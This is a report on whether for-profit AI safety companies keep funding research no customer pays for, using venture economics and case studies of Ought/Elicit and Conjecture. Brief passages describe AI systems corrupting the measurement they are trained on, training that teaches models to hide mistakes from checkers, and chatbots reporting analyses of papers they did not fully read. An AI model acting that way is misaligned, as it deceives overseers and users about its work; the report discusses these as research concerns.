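# Can for-profit AI safety startups sustain research that no customer pays for?

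## Why some safety research has no buyer, and how venture funding works

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including from systems much more capable than today's. One large part of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when the systems become very capable. Another is interpretability, which studies the internal parts of neural networks to explain how they work. Universities, non-profit institutes and the big AI labs do much of this work, and a few philanthropists fund a good deal of it.

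Some researchers started companies instead. Conjecture, Goodfire and Safe Superintelligence were companies from the start. Ought and Apollo Research began as non-profits, and companies later grew out of them. AE Studio was already a consulting business when it began spending part of its profits on alignment, and Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers, also began as a safety company. The founders of these companies pointed to research problems they thought others were neglecting and planned to pay for work on them with investors' money, revenue, or both.

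Some safety research has no customer. A bank will pay for a tool that stops its chatbot from leaking account details, but it is much harder to find a buyer for a theory of why some future system might resist being switched off. Unpaid research here means research that no customer buys, even though the researchers draw salaries. Investors, grants or profits from other work must cover its cost. A company's survival doesn't guarantee that its unpaid research will continue, because the company may survive by dropping it.

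### Why nobody buys it

The general problem is older than AI safety. Two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied why private firms would spend too little on basic research, which aims at understanding without a particular application in view. Richard Nelson addressed the question in a 1959 paper on the economics of basic research, and Kenneth Arrow did so in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

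Some safety research has no buyer because its benefits go to everyone. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, in *Back to Basics* (2019), quote Nelson's remark that "Successful basic research projects very often have practical value in many fields." The firm that pays for the research sells in only a few of those fields, so it collects a fraction of the value. Suppose an alignment researcher shows that a common way of training models also teaches them to hide their mistakes from the people checking them. Every developer that reads the result can change its training, making its users a little safer. Neither the developers nor the users have a reason to pay, because they get the benefit anyway.

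Copying is a second obstacle. Arrow observed that whoever buys a piece of information can reproduce it at almost no cost and so compete with the seller. He also observed that a buyer cannot tell what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Patents help only in part, because using an idea tends to reveal it and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. For example, the inventors of a new interpretability method might be able to find which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. If they publish the method, a large laboratory can rebuild it without them, but if they keep it secret, they must persuade that laboratory to buy something it cannot inspect.

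The third obstacle is the long lag between starting basic research and having something to sell, which Nelson argued puts off firms that worry about surviving the next few years. Corrigibility research, an example from alignment, studies how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down even when that conflicts with its goals. The customers who would need this most are the operators of systems that do not exist yet. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a small grant programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund, awarded $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. That total would pay one researcher on $250,000 a year for about six months.

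Arrow concluded that getting enough research would require funding from the government or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss. He expected private companies to fund too little because research is risky, its owner can capture only part of its value, and it can serve any number of users once it exists. Venture capital, which is money invested in young companies for a share of ownership, addresses the risk by spreading it over many companies. It does little about the other two problems, because rivals can still copy the results and people who never pay can still benefit from them.

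Akcigit and colleagues fitted a model of economic growth to the research spending of French firms between 2000 and 2006, and estimated that firms fail to capture 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries. The total amount of research in their model was close to ideal, but too much of it was applied and too little was basic. A flat subsidy for all private research made this imbalance worse. The best policy they found would subsidise basic research at 49% and applied research at 11%. Because the model describes French industry two decades ago, the 68% can't be assumed to hold for AI. The finding about the balance between basic and applied research seems more likely to apply, since extra commercial money in a field can easily go to work that firms were already inclined to do.

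Nelson predicted that firms active in many lines of business would do more basic research, because they could expect an unplanned discovery to be useful somewhere in the company. Consistent with this, Akcigit and colleagues found in the same data that firms with a wider range of activities put a larger share of their research money into basic work. This pattern suggests that a startup with a single product would put a smaller share into it.

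In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of his original paper, but he said he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent the results of basic research. After studying the transistor, he also no longer believed that basic researchers work with little thought of practical use. Much of what people call basic research starts from a puzzle about why some technology behaves as it does. Interpretability fits that description well, because a scientist who wants to understand a network and an engineer who wants to debug it may need the same tool. So the lack of a buyer is a matter of degree, and it can change as the technology spreads.

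Some firms also knowingly pay for basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises an article on their reasons by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. A firm may need to take part in a research community to stay in touch with it, employees may have their own motives for doing research, and research can signal competence where a government is the only buyer. A safety company has most of these reasons too, above all the need to hire researchers who want to publish. These reasons favour research that outsiders will notice, which may or may not address the founding gap.

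### Grants and venture capital compared

Philanthropic money for AI safety grew fast in 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest grantmaker in the field, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168M to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351M in 2025. It expected to commit over $1B in 2026 and committed $352M in August alone. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $409M because it counts all of two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. The funders in Manifund's table total about $566M for 2025 and about $1.85B expected for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another.

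These sums are small compared with venture capital. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for AI safety work and makes grants, puts venture investment in AI at about $190B in 2025. That is about 335 times the philanthropic total that year. Even the 2026 giving, if it all arrives, would be about 1% of the 2025 venture figure.

The ratio is accurate but not very informative, because nearly all of the $190B went to companies with no interest in alignment. A safety founder needs to know how much an alignment company could raise and on what terms. Comparing the sizes of individual rounds and grants is more informative. BlueDot's example is Flapping Airplanes, an AI startup that raised $180M in one round, about what some of the largest safety grantmakers give in a year. That comparison was striking when Coefficient's annual total was $168M, but it is much less so now. According to Manifund,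 Coefficient made a single grant of $160M to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026, and in September it invited founders to apply for between $200,000 and more than $200M.

The number of people who decide which research gets funded has changed less, and it remains small. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total in Manifund's table and over 70% of the 2025 total. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many new donors. A researcher whose project does not appeal to one or two grantmakers still has few other places to apply. There are far more venture investors, but they all want much the same thing when it comes to profit.

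### The argument for startups

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, in their essay for BlueDot Impact, make the fullest case for founding safety companies. They grant that markets are bad at pricing safety, but argue that companies, unlike non-profits, can raise money quickly, offer employees shares, and learn from customers what goes wrong when people deploy AI. They compare an AI application to a card payment, which passes through a shop terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank. A regulator could try to stop all fraud at the bank, but fraud can also be caught at the other steps. Similarly, a company that sells monitoring or filtering software can catch problems that the model's developer never sees.

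They also think that revenue corrects mistakes. A grant-funded researcher can spend years on the wrong problem as long as the grantmaker stays persuaded, while a company can learn of its mistake from a lack of customers. They therefore think that drift, a lasting shift away from the gap a startup was founded to fill, is often healthy, because the gap may have been badly chosen. They concede that many safety startups will move into work that makes AI more capable or into neighbouring markets, and that businesses "will not currently pay for" a good deal of worthwhile work. That unfunded work includes the research this report is about. Revenue is good evidence of whether somebody wants a product, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a theory of corrigibility is correct.

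Mawby and Landes also give good historical examples of firms paying for public benefits. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt, Apple put fingerprint data in a separate chip, and Cloudflare protects small, vulnerable websites free of charge. But as Mawby and Landes note, these are all large firms with established businesses. A startup living on its investors' money can afford much less. Both authors also have a stake in the question, since Mawby is building a safety company and Landes started BlueDot's incubator for founders.

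Apart, an organisation that runs research hackathons and fellowships in AI safety, had made a similar case earlier in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post from the time when the regulation of 2024 and 2025 was still to come. It contrasted more than $67B of yearly investment in AI with $250M for safety and proposed that safety researchers reach for the larger pot by selling monitoring, auditing, interpretability tools and defences against cyberattack. One of its better points is about cost: studying a whole large model takes so much computing power that interpretability at that scale probably needs commercial infrastructure. (Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, has since argued for "safety products", tools that customers buy today and that should also reduce the risks from much more capable AI.)

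The best objection came from a commenter who suspected that a substantial part of the $67B already went to reliability, security, monitoring, interpretability and oversight. The evidence was anecdotal: most of the AI work at the commenter's own job, which had nothing to do with alignment, was of this kind. Someone replying from Apart's side agreed completely and said the post's main point was that the field had failed to use commercial markets. But conceding the objection weakens the post's argument more than the reply acknowledges. If businesses already pay for reliable and secure AI, a safety startup that sells reliability and security is entering a market that others serve, though it may do the work better or sooner. The neglected work is what remains after the market has bought what it wants, so by definition it has no buyer.

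Readers raised a different objection with Mawby and Landes, that companies that begin with a safety mission tend to abandon it, so a new one should have to show why it would be different. One of the two writers replied that Anthropic was the strongest example, and that there were too few others to call it a pattern. Apart's own appendix is closer to the sceptics' view than its main text is. It advises founders to take investment late, write their bylaws heavily in their own favour, and remember that "investors invest for profit".

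### What a venture fund needs back

An example with invented numbers shows why investors push as they do. The managers of a venture fund raise $100M from outsiders such as pension funds and university endowments, and promise to return the proceeds in about ten years. They buy minority stakes in 25 young companies at $4M each, knowing that most will end up worth little. A stake turns into cash when the company exits, meaning that somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange.

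Suppose the fund owns 10% of one of these companies at exit. For that single stake to bring back the whole $100M, the company has to sell for $1B, because a tenth of $1B is $100M. This "returns the fund" once. The outsiders then have their money back after ten years and have earned nothing. If they hope for three times their money, the fund needs $300M, and at 10% ownership that means exits worth $3B in all. (Managers' fees, left out here, push the figure higher.)

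An alignment company in the same portfolio might employ 20 people, sell $6M of audits and consulting a year, cover its costs and regularly publish useful research that no customer pays for. It would be a successful research institute. If a larger firm buys it for $30M, the fund receives $3M, or 3% of what it needs to break even. If nobody buys it and it pays no dividends, the fund receives nothing. For the investor, a company that stays small and solvent forever is little better than a failure, so the fund's partners will usually prefer that the founders try for something much bigger, even at a high risk of collapse.

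Some investors may still accept research that no customer pays for, because they make money when somebody later pays more for their shares. A buyer may pay for a talented team, or for the chance that a line of research will turn into a large product. Venture money can therefore support research that earns nothing, but only while the investors who would fund the next round think it could lead to a billion-dollar company.

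### Runway

How long investors' patience lasts depends on the company's runway, the time it can operate on the cash it holds at its current rate of spending. In another invented example, a company with $10M in the bank employs 20 people, each costing $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space. It spends $5M a year, so its runway is two years. Computing costs would shorten that, sharply for a company that trains large models.

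Startups raise money in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), each usually larger and at a higher valuation than the one before. A round might take six months to arrange, so founders with two years of funding need something that will impress investors after about 18 months. Say that five of the 20 people do research that no customer pays for, at a cost of $1.25M a year. Laying them off extends the runway from two years to two years and eight months. Moving them to a product that brings in $1.25M a year extends it by the same amount and gives the founders revenue to show in the next round. The five researchers can therefore end up building the product even if everyone at the company still supports alignment research.

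Grants also run out, but a grant-funded laboratory does not need an exit, and its funding can look ample. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, announced that it had obtained commitments of more than $30M during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). At the invented company's costs, $30M would fund the same 20 people for six years.

### What to ask of each company

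The answers to five questions are better evidence of what happened to a company's research than its own account of its mission or the size of its last funding round, both of which are weak evidence. The questions apply equally to a consulting firm and to a laboratory with billions in the bank.

1. What gap did the founders name at the start? Their early announcements matter most here, because later accounts tend to fit the mission to whatever the company ended up doing.
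2. Who supplies the money, and what do they expect for it? A venture fund expects an exit and a grantmaker expects a report. Legal form bears on this too, as with the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.
3. What does the company sell, and to whom? A tool for inspecting large models, sold to the people who build them, keeps its makers close to the founding gap. A general business product may keep them nowhere near it.
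4. What unpaid research has it published? This means work that outsiders can read and use, and that no customer ordered.
5. What changed once the investors or the revenue arrived? The useful comparison is between the year before the money and the two or three years after it.

Drift is a lasting shift of staff, publications or stated purpose away from the research gap a company was founded to fill. A company has not drifted if everyone drops their research for a quarter to finish a product and then returns to it. Nor has it drifted if its researchers try a new technique on the same problem, or if it starts selling software while the same number of people keep working on the original question. Drift is clear when the researchers leave, nobody replaces them, the company describes its purpose in new words, and all of this is still true after the next round of funding. Calling this drift does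 not settle whether the company is to blame. Mawby and Landes may be right that the first idea was a poor one, and continuing to work on a problem that others have since solved helps nobody.

Publications are the easiest of these things to count, but the count alone can mislead in either direction. Arrow pointed out that basic research is likely to be profitable for the firm that does it only if other firms cannot use the results, so a company may keep working on its founding gap but stop sharing what it finds. Its publication count then falls although the research continues, and outsiders get much less from it. Conversely, a company that wants to recruit may publish more papers each year while their subject moves steadily towards its product. Papers also appear late, so a good year for publications may reflect the work of people who left the year before. When those people continue the research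 at a university or a rival laboratory, the company's count drops to zero. Staff numbers and job advertisements help to tell these cases apart, but private companies seldom publish how many people work on what.

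## Ought and Elicit: from alignment non-profit to research-software company

Elicit sells AI software that finds, reads and summarises scientific papers. It began inside Ought, an alignment non-profit. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the cognitive scientist who led Ought, now runs Elicit. Ought originally studied whether people, and later machines, could split hard thinking into steps small enough for someone to check.

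### Factored cognition and process supervision

Factored cognition was Ought's name for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question and can call on 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. If each assistant has 100 assistants of their own, the second level alone has 10,000 people and 2,500 hours of thinking, though nobody spends more than 15 minutes on the problem.

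This method matters for alignment because machines could take the assistants' places. Nobody can check an argument that took 2,500 hours to make, but a person can check one 15-minute piece of it. If every piece passes, there may be reason to trust the whole. Ought was founded to find out whether there is, and for which kinds of question. Owain Evans, a researcher on Ought's board, wrote that its experiments were meant to test whether two related alignment proposals were viable. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has copies of the model as assistants. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge.

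The staff later described the same idea in terms of AI training. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising outcomes, or adjusting a system according to how good its results look, with supervising process, or judging whether each step was the right one. Engineers had no record of earlier launches to rely on, but they trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood the plan and the parts.

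Ought gave two arguments for training AI on process rather than on results alone. The first was that results come quickly for some tasks, such as keeping people watching videos, and slowly or never for others, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades. AI trained only on results will therefore improve at tasks with quick results and lag on the rest. The second was that, for a system that learns to score well, corrupting the measurement may one day become easier than doing the job. A system is safer in this respect if people understand the role of each of its parts, because it has less room to corrupt the measurement.

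Ought's own example of a decomposed question was whether to take iron supplements. With invented studies filled in, it runs like this:

1. Clarify the question. The person asking is a woman of 30 with low iron in her blood, and she wants to be less tired.
2. Search for studies. Suppose the search finds three.
3. Ask the same small questions of each. Does it cover people like her? Is it a randomised trial, or an analysis that pools such trials? Is the risk of bias acceptable?
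4. Study A, a careful randomised trial of women with low iron, passes on all counts. Study B only surveyed people who already took the pills. Study C randomised male cyclists whose iron was normal.
5. Drop B and C and summarise A. If no study had passed, loosen the question and search again.

Another reader could check any of these answers against the paper in a few minutes. A question that is still too big, like the one about bias, splits further into whether the patients knew which pill they were taking and how many dropped out. If the advice turns out to be bad, someone can find the step that went wrong. An outcome-trained system would answer the whole question in a single step and learn from readers' ratings, so readers who hoped for a "yes" would train it to give one.

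The same essay contains the best objection to all this. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with such structured systems, then replaced them with systems trained end to end, which worked much better. Training all the parts of even a good decomposition together will usually raise its score on any single measure, but the parts then stop meaning anything on their own. Ought thought it was undecided which tasks would be done by process-based systems and which by outcome-based ones. It hoped that if outcome-trained systems began to cause trouble, people would switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided someone had already learned how to build them.

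### What the experiments found

The early work used people instead of models. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described Mosaic, an app for breaking questions down, and planned a test with about five participants. Ought also published a technical report with collaborators at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, on whether machine learning could predict the judgments people would reach after thinking for a long time. By late 2019, more than 60 participants were contributing over 150 hours a week in total.

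Ought reported its main result in January 2020. The staff wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Ought (2020) reported that judgments of the bare claim were no better than chance at telling true from false. Judgments beat chance across a range of settings when one or two levels of supporting argument were added, because participants could spot implausible steps in arguments for false claims. The finding is real but small, and Ought listed methodological limitations. Film reviews are far easier to judge than anything for which an advanced AI would need supervision. A negative result would also have been weak evidence, since the experiment used only two levels of argument and a few dozen people, far fewer than the trees in the thought experiment.

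### From grant-funded project to company

Ought announced $3.8 million in donations in 2020, after the film-review report. By the end of that year it had taken up forecasting, and in 2021 it built Elicit. Literature review suited the founding idea because a reader can't tell from a summary whether it left out the best trial and has to rely on how the reviewer searched. Ought wanted Elicit to increase the amount of good reasoning in the world and, as a working system with supervised steps, to help people understand how to build safe advanced AI.

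In September 2023, Ought spun out Elicit by selling its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation and transferring most of the non-profit's staff there (Ought, 2023). Board members Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt decided on the sale. Ought said that none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company and that they had relied on non-profit lawyers and an independent valuation. They chose to sell mainly because a company could raise money and scale up the work, but they also thought the shares Ought received in the company made the deal financially sound. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, and said it might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

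Elicit started with $9 million in seed funding from a group led by Fifty Years, a fund for science-heavy startups, and from individual investors, some with alignment expertise. It then had more than 200,000 monthly users. In 2025 Elicit raised a $22 million Series A at a $100 million valuation, led by Spark Capital and Footwork, and reported more than 400,000 monthly users. The two rounds total $31 million in venture capital, about eight times the donations announced in 2020. By October 2026 Elicit claimed on its website that "over 5 million researchers" trusted it, but it gave no time period for that number, so it can't be compared with the monthly figures.

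Neither the Series A announcement nor Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of an April update to its investors, gives a revenue figure. The closest substitute is a count of large customers. The update reports company-wide agreements with about 30% of the 20 biggest pharmaceutical firms, or about six, and the introduction to a later podcast interview with the founders gives the number as seven.

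### Publications before and after the sale

| When | What came out | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| **Ought** | | |
| 2018 | Report on predicting slow human judgments | Machine-learning research |
| January 2020 | Film-review experiment, with its full dataset | Experiment with people |
| From about 2021 | ICE, a tool for viewing the steps a language model takes, and a tutorial on factored cognition | Software and teaching |
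| April 2022 | The case for supervising process | Essay |
| **Elicit** | | |
| October 2023 | Statement on AI safety | Statement of intent |
| February 2024 | Argument that safer systems can also bring immediate value | Essay |
| January 2025 | Case against relying on reinforcement learning | Essay |
| November 2025 | Post on AI for human reasoning | Essay |
| April and May 2026 | Posts on hard-to-verify tasks and on planning | Essays |
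| August 2026 | Test of models on drug-development decisions | Benchmark |

Before the sale, outsiders got data and code they could build on. Elicit has kept writing about its mission, but most of those posts are arguments, and it has published few new experiments on factored cognition itself. The 2026 benchmark comes closest to research, although Elicit announced it on the same day as a new product and reported that the product set the best score. This is less than Elicit promised in October 2023, when it said it would build on the team's work on factored cognition and show users, companies and the big AI laboratories how a process-based system should work.

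Other groups have tested factored cognition. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got the language model GPT-3 to solve toy arithmetic problems it otherwise couldn't by having it work through them in parts. EleutherAI offered this only as preliminary evidence that factored cognition could work in real models. Anthropic researchers went further in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with methods that split a question into sub-questions, measuring how often the model was right and how faithfully its written steps explained its answer. The decomposition methods still performed well and gave more faithful explanations. This work bears directly on Ought's question, and Anthropic, a large developer with its own reasons to want readable models, paid for it. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI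 safety centre, also teaches factored cognition and credits it to Ought. The idea has therefore survived outside Elicit, though these are separate pieces of work and none amounts to a successor to Ought.

### Did Elicit scale up the research or drop it?

The founders would say that Elicit applies the original idea at scale, and its design gives them considerable support. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller described asking Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. He said that the general-purpose chatbots, when asked afterwards how many they had read, answered that it was fewer than 100. In Elicit, the AI writes a short program that directs other AI agents to screen every paper and then extract data from it, and the steps run as written. His co-founder Jungwon Byun said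 that paper 9,999 gets the same treatment as paper 5. The comparison was informal, and Stuhlmüller sells one of the three products. Still, a model producing a convincing report without doing the reading is just the kind of failure the 2022 essay warned about.

But the essay was about how to train AI, and Elicit does not train models for this purpose. It runs models that other companies have trained largely on outcomes, with a little fine-tuning, mainly for efficiency. Running the steps as written guarantees that the model was told to read each paper, but is much weaker evidence that it understood them. Stuhlmüller acknowledged this gap, describing Elicit as one of several efforts to patch the problem a level above the models. He considers it an open question whether checking outputs or checking process will work better. He also guessed that the laboratories do little to evaluate whether a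 model's process was good, so the hoped-for influence on them is hard to see.

Byun reported from ICE that checking a model's work by going through its steps in order was slow and didn't scale. Independent tests, such as changing an input to see whether the conclusion changes, were more useful. If that holds up, it qualifies Ought's original hope that people could trust a long argument by inspecting its pieces. Byun shared this lesson in conversation, though it would have made a good paper.

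No investor forced Ought to turn towards a product. It moved from experiments on people to forecasting in 2020 and to building Elicit in 2021, when its money came from donors. Researchers had a good reason to move then, since language models were becoming able to do the small tasks that Ought had needed dozens of people for. Ought also kept releasing tools and tutorials for factored cognition while it was building Elicit. The dates are evidence against part of the less flattering account, that Elicit dropped the open question because customers pay for literature review.

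The need for revenue has clearly shaped what came after. Elicit wrote in its investor update that "we can't start with problems that don't have good revenue potential" and that organisations prefer to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs", which is awkward for a company that specialises in work that is hard to measure. It settled on health economics, where drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its price. Elicit concedes in the update that much of this work is persuading the authorities to accept a drug, that the field is not the most central one for managing the arrival of advanced AI, and that it relies on a kind of clinical data that isn't available for the hardest decisions about alignment. The company plans to prove itself in pharma and then expand into policy and government. It already has a head of government partnerships, according to its *Our team*, but the products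 it announced in the summer of 2026 were mostly for scientific research teams.

There are few outside assessments. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, said that very few for-profit teams had been as consistent in pursuing their mission, but he said this while introducing his guests. In the only comment under Evans's post on the film-review experiment, a reader asks what became of the work and what that implies for alignment schemes built on factored cognition, and nobody has replied.

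Labenz's praise and the commenter's puzzlement are compatible. Elicit still describes its purpose much as Ought did, and it uses task decomposition every day. Its customers will pay to find out whether the method gives reliable answers about drugs. They have much less reason to care whether it would keep an AI system honest when the system is more capable than its supervisors, and that was the part of Ought's question that needed donors. Most of the people who worked on that part now work for Elicit, so the public research programme has moved away from it, although the mission statement has changed little. Ought's shares could one day fund a return to that research, but only if Elicit makes money for its investors first.

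## Conjecture: a venture-funded alignment laboratory

Conjecture was a London company that tried to do alignment research at scale with investors' money. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started it in late 2021 and announced it in April 2022. It had investors from the beginning, which makes it a more direct test of venture funding than Ought, which relied on donations for years before its staff moved to a company. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

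### The plan

Leahy and Black co-founded EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an attempt to build an open copy of GPT-3. Most of Conjecture's early staff came from EleutherAI or from independent research. Alfour had run an engineering firm of more than 30 people that worked on the Tezos cryptocurrency. The investors the founders named were Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Daniel Gross; Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

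Two anonymous writers, one of them a technical safety researcher, published a long account of Conjecture in June 2023 in the series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They estimated its 2022 funding at roughly $10M, most of it commercial investment. That is close to what Elicit raised in its seed round a year later.

The founders said that a for-profit company could raise investment quickly while leaving them as free as possible to expand their alignment research. Leahy also planned to build and test product ideas on top of the company's own language models. If this had worked, profits from products would have paid for research that nobody buys. Until there were profits, investors would have to fund the research.

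According to the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, Conjecture's initial research directions were new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability methods that would work at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment. None of them had an obvious customer in 2022, and the history and philosophy of alignment seems unlikely ever to have one.

### What the researchers produced in 2022

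Much of Conjecture's early work was on interpretability. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so neuron-by-neuron explanations of a network tend to be confusing. Conjecture's researchers looked for better units of explanation.

In one proposal, the polytope lens, Black, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues suggested explaining networks through regions of their possible inputs. In a simple network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Holding that pattern fixed reduces the whole network to one linear formula, which is easy to analyse. Two neurons allow at most four patterns and ten allow at most 1,024. Each pattern that occurs covers its own flat-sided region of possible inputs, called a polytope.

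Sharkey also led the company's work on sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that learn to describe a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list. If one neuron responds to both legal language and recipes, researchers hope the list will contain a separate entry for each. Other staff used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break a model's tables of weights into directions ranked by strength, then looked for directions with a meaning people could understand.

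The best-received conceptual work came from two people who published together under the name janus. They argued that a large language model is best thought of as a simulator of characters. The same model can continue a doctor's letter or a conspiracy theorist's rant by simulating the writer, so asking what the model itself believes may be the wrong question.

Conjecture also spent money on training other people. In 2022, Adam Shimi ran an incubator there for independent conceptual researchers. Judging by his own retrospective, it seems to have missed its goals. The company was also the legal and financial host for the London cohorts of MATS and ARENA, two training programmes for safety researchers.

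Some of the company's interpretability work influenced later research. A former Conjecture researcher wrote in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) that he got into interpretability there and "helped start the SAE boom", the later rush of research on sparse autoencoders. He was judging his own contribution, but a commenter under the 2023 critique gave some support, saying they knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on sparse coding and weight matrices.

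### Cognitive emulation

In November 2022, about seven months after its public launch, Conjecture began moving to a new agenda called cognitive emulation. Leahy and Alfour called it "a naive AI safety proposal" in the title of their post. They wanted to build systems with known limits that reason roughly as people do, instead of systems that give good answers for reasons nobody can follow.

Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to decide flood claims. It could give the whole file to a powerful model, which replies "approve" and, if asked, writes an explanation that may have little to do with how it reached the answer. A system in the spirit of cognitive emulation would work through the claim much as a clerk does:

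1. One part reads the claim and extracts the address, the date and the list of damaged goods.
2. Another part looks up whether there was a flood at that address on that date.
3. A third finds the clauses of the policy that apply and quotes them.
4. Ordinary software adds up the sums and applies the limit in the policy.
5. The system puts the results together in a short argument that a human clerk could check line by line.

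Each part can access only what its step requires, so an engineer should be able to say in advance what the system cannot do, such as contact the claimant or move money. Its mistakes should be of a kind that people recognise.

The critics thought this resembled process supervision, which Ought had promoted. But Ought mostly wanted to know whether people could trust a long chain of reasoning, while Conjecture put more weight on limiting what a system can do. In both cases, the individual parts may still be language models that nobody fully understands. A part that only has to quote insurance clauses may be able to do much more, and the argument for safety depends on that extra ability never mattering.

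Much of this could be sold. Insurers, banks and hospitals have reasons to pay for software that keeps to its assigned task and leaves a record for an auditor. But like Elicit's customers, they would have little reason to pay for evidence that the method still works when the parts are far more capable than today's. Cognitive emulation would need that evidence to be an answer to the alignment problem. The new agenda was probably easier to fund than the work on polytopes, but its hardest part was still research that no customer paid for.

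Conjecture's work on cognitive emulation was also harder for outsiders to follow. In its first few months the company adopted a strict policy on information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. Staff worked on separate projects, some of which their colleagues might not know about, and only Leahy had access to all of them. The critics wrote that Conjecture was withholding details of cognitive emulation under this policy and had not answered commenters who asked for a concrete research path. A company can sell software without publishing how it works, so after Conjecture changed direction, outsiders could no longer judge its research from its papers.

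### The critique and the replies

The critics' harshest charge was that most of Conjecture's public research was weaker than the average machine-learning conference paper. They said that even several of its short posts combined would at best match a workshop paper, and complained of isolated observations, unclear hypotheses, evidence that looked cherry-picked, and a lack of peer-reviewed work. They preferred the output of Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory with similar funding and similarly inexperienced recruits.

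Conjecture's executives called the document a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They did agree that their research output had been weak and said they had already written this publicly, but they objected that the critics had not engaged with their current direction. The critics replied that there was little public information about that direction.

The commenter who had mentioned the early research's influence on independent researchers also gave the best defence of it. Conjecture had found its first big project too slow, so it began a new research sprint roughly every two weeks, publishing preliminary results and moving on when they looked unpromising. The commenter thought it fairer to judge this process than the typical result, because a laboratory that works this way is looking for one large success and most of its output will be unimpressive. Three people had done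 some of the influential work in two weeks. Critics answered that the cost of the failed projects also counts, and that $10M and a team of about 20 was a lot to spend on speculation. Another commenter, who knew some of the founders from EleutherAI, thought only a few posts, including the one on polytopes, had reached the expected standard.

Judging by the evidence available in 2023, the critics were right that most of Conjecture's work was thin. The later interest in sparse autoencoders counts in Conjecture's favour, though the critics could not have given it full weight when they wrote. But a company earns nothing when other laboratories take up research it paid for, which is the problem Arrow described.

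The critics also thought Conjecture had grown too fast, from four people in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023. Startups usually stay small until they know what customers want, and the critics thought an alignment laboratory should stay small until it has a research agenda worth expanding. It is harder to tell whether an alignment agenda is working than whether a product sells, so a large team can settle on the wrong project and defend it. The sympathetic commenter thought outsiders lacked the context to tell a company whom to hire. But the critics' worry had some basis, because Conjecture had already changed direction once and lost people as a result. The pair behind janus left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the move to cognitive emulation. At the hypothetical $250,000 a person per year used earlier, 22 people would spend $10M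 in under two years.

The most relevant criticism is that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. The critics expected investors with little interest in alignment to push for profit, and thought the obvious ways to make one were bad. They argued that anyone could copy a successful product built on a language model, perhaps using a better model from one of the big laboratories. Conjecture would then have to train leading models itself, which would speed up the race it wanted to slow, or pay its competitors for theirs. Its only product at the time was Verbalize, a consumer transcription service released in early 2023. The critics thought it was easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives such as Whisper, and it had several established competitors. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products.

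The critics saw a precedent in EleutherAI, which got its computing power from CoreWeave, a company that then used EleutherAI's models to sell access to a language model. They thought EleutherAI had produced little safety research under Leahy partly because its sponsors wanted powerful models. As a safeguard, they suggested "springing governance", under which the votes attached to Conjecture's shares would pass to a board of outside advisers once some trigger was met, such as investment above a set amount. The founders would keep their financial stake.

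The executives replied that the critics were blaming the wrong people. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. This is a serious answer to the worry about an AI race, but it leaves open what would happen, when Conjecture needed revenue, to its own research that no customer paid for.

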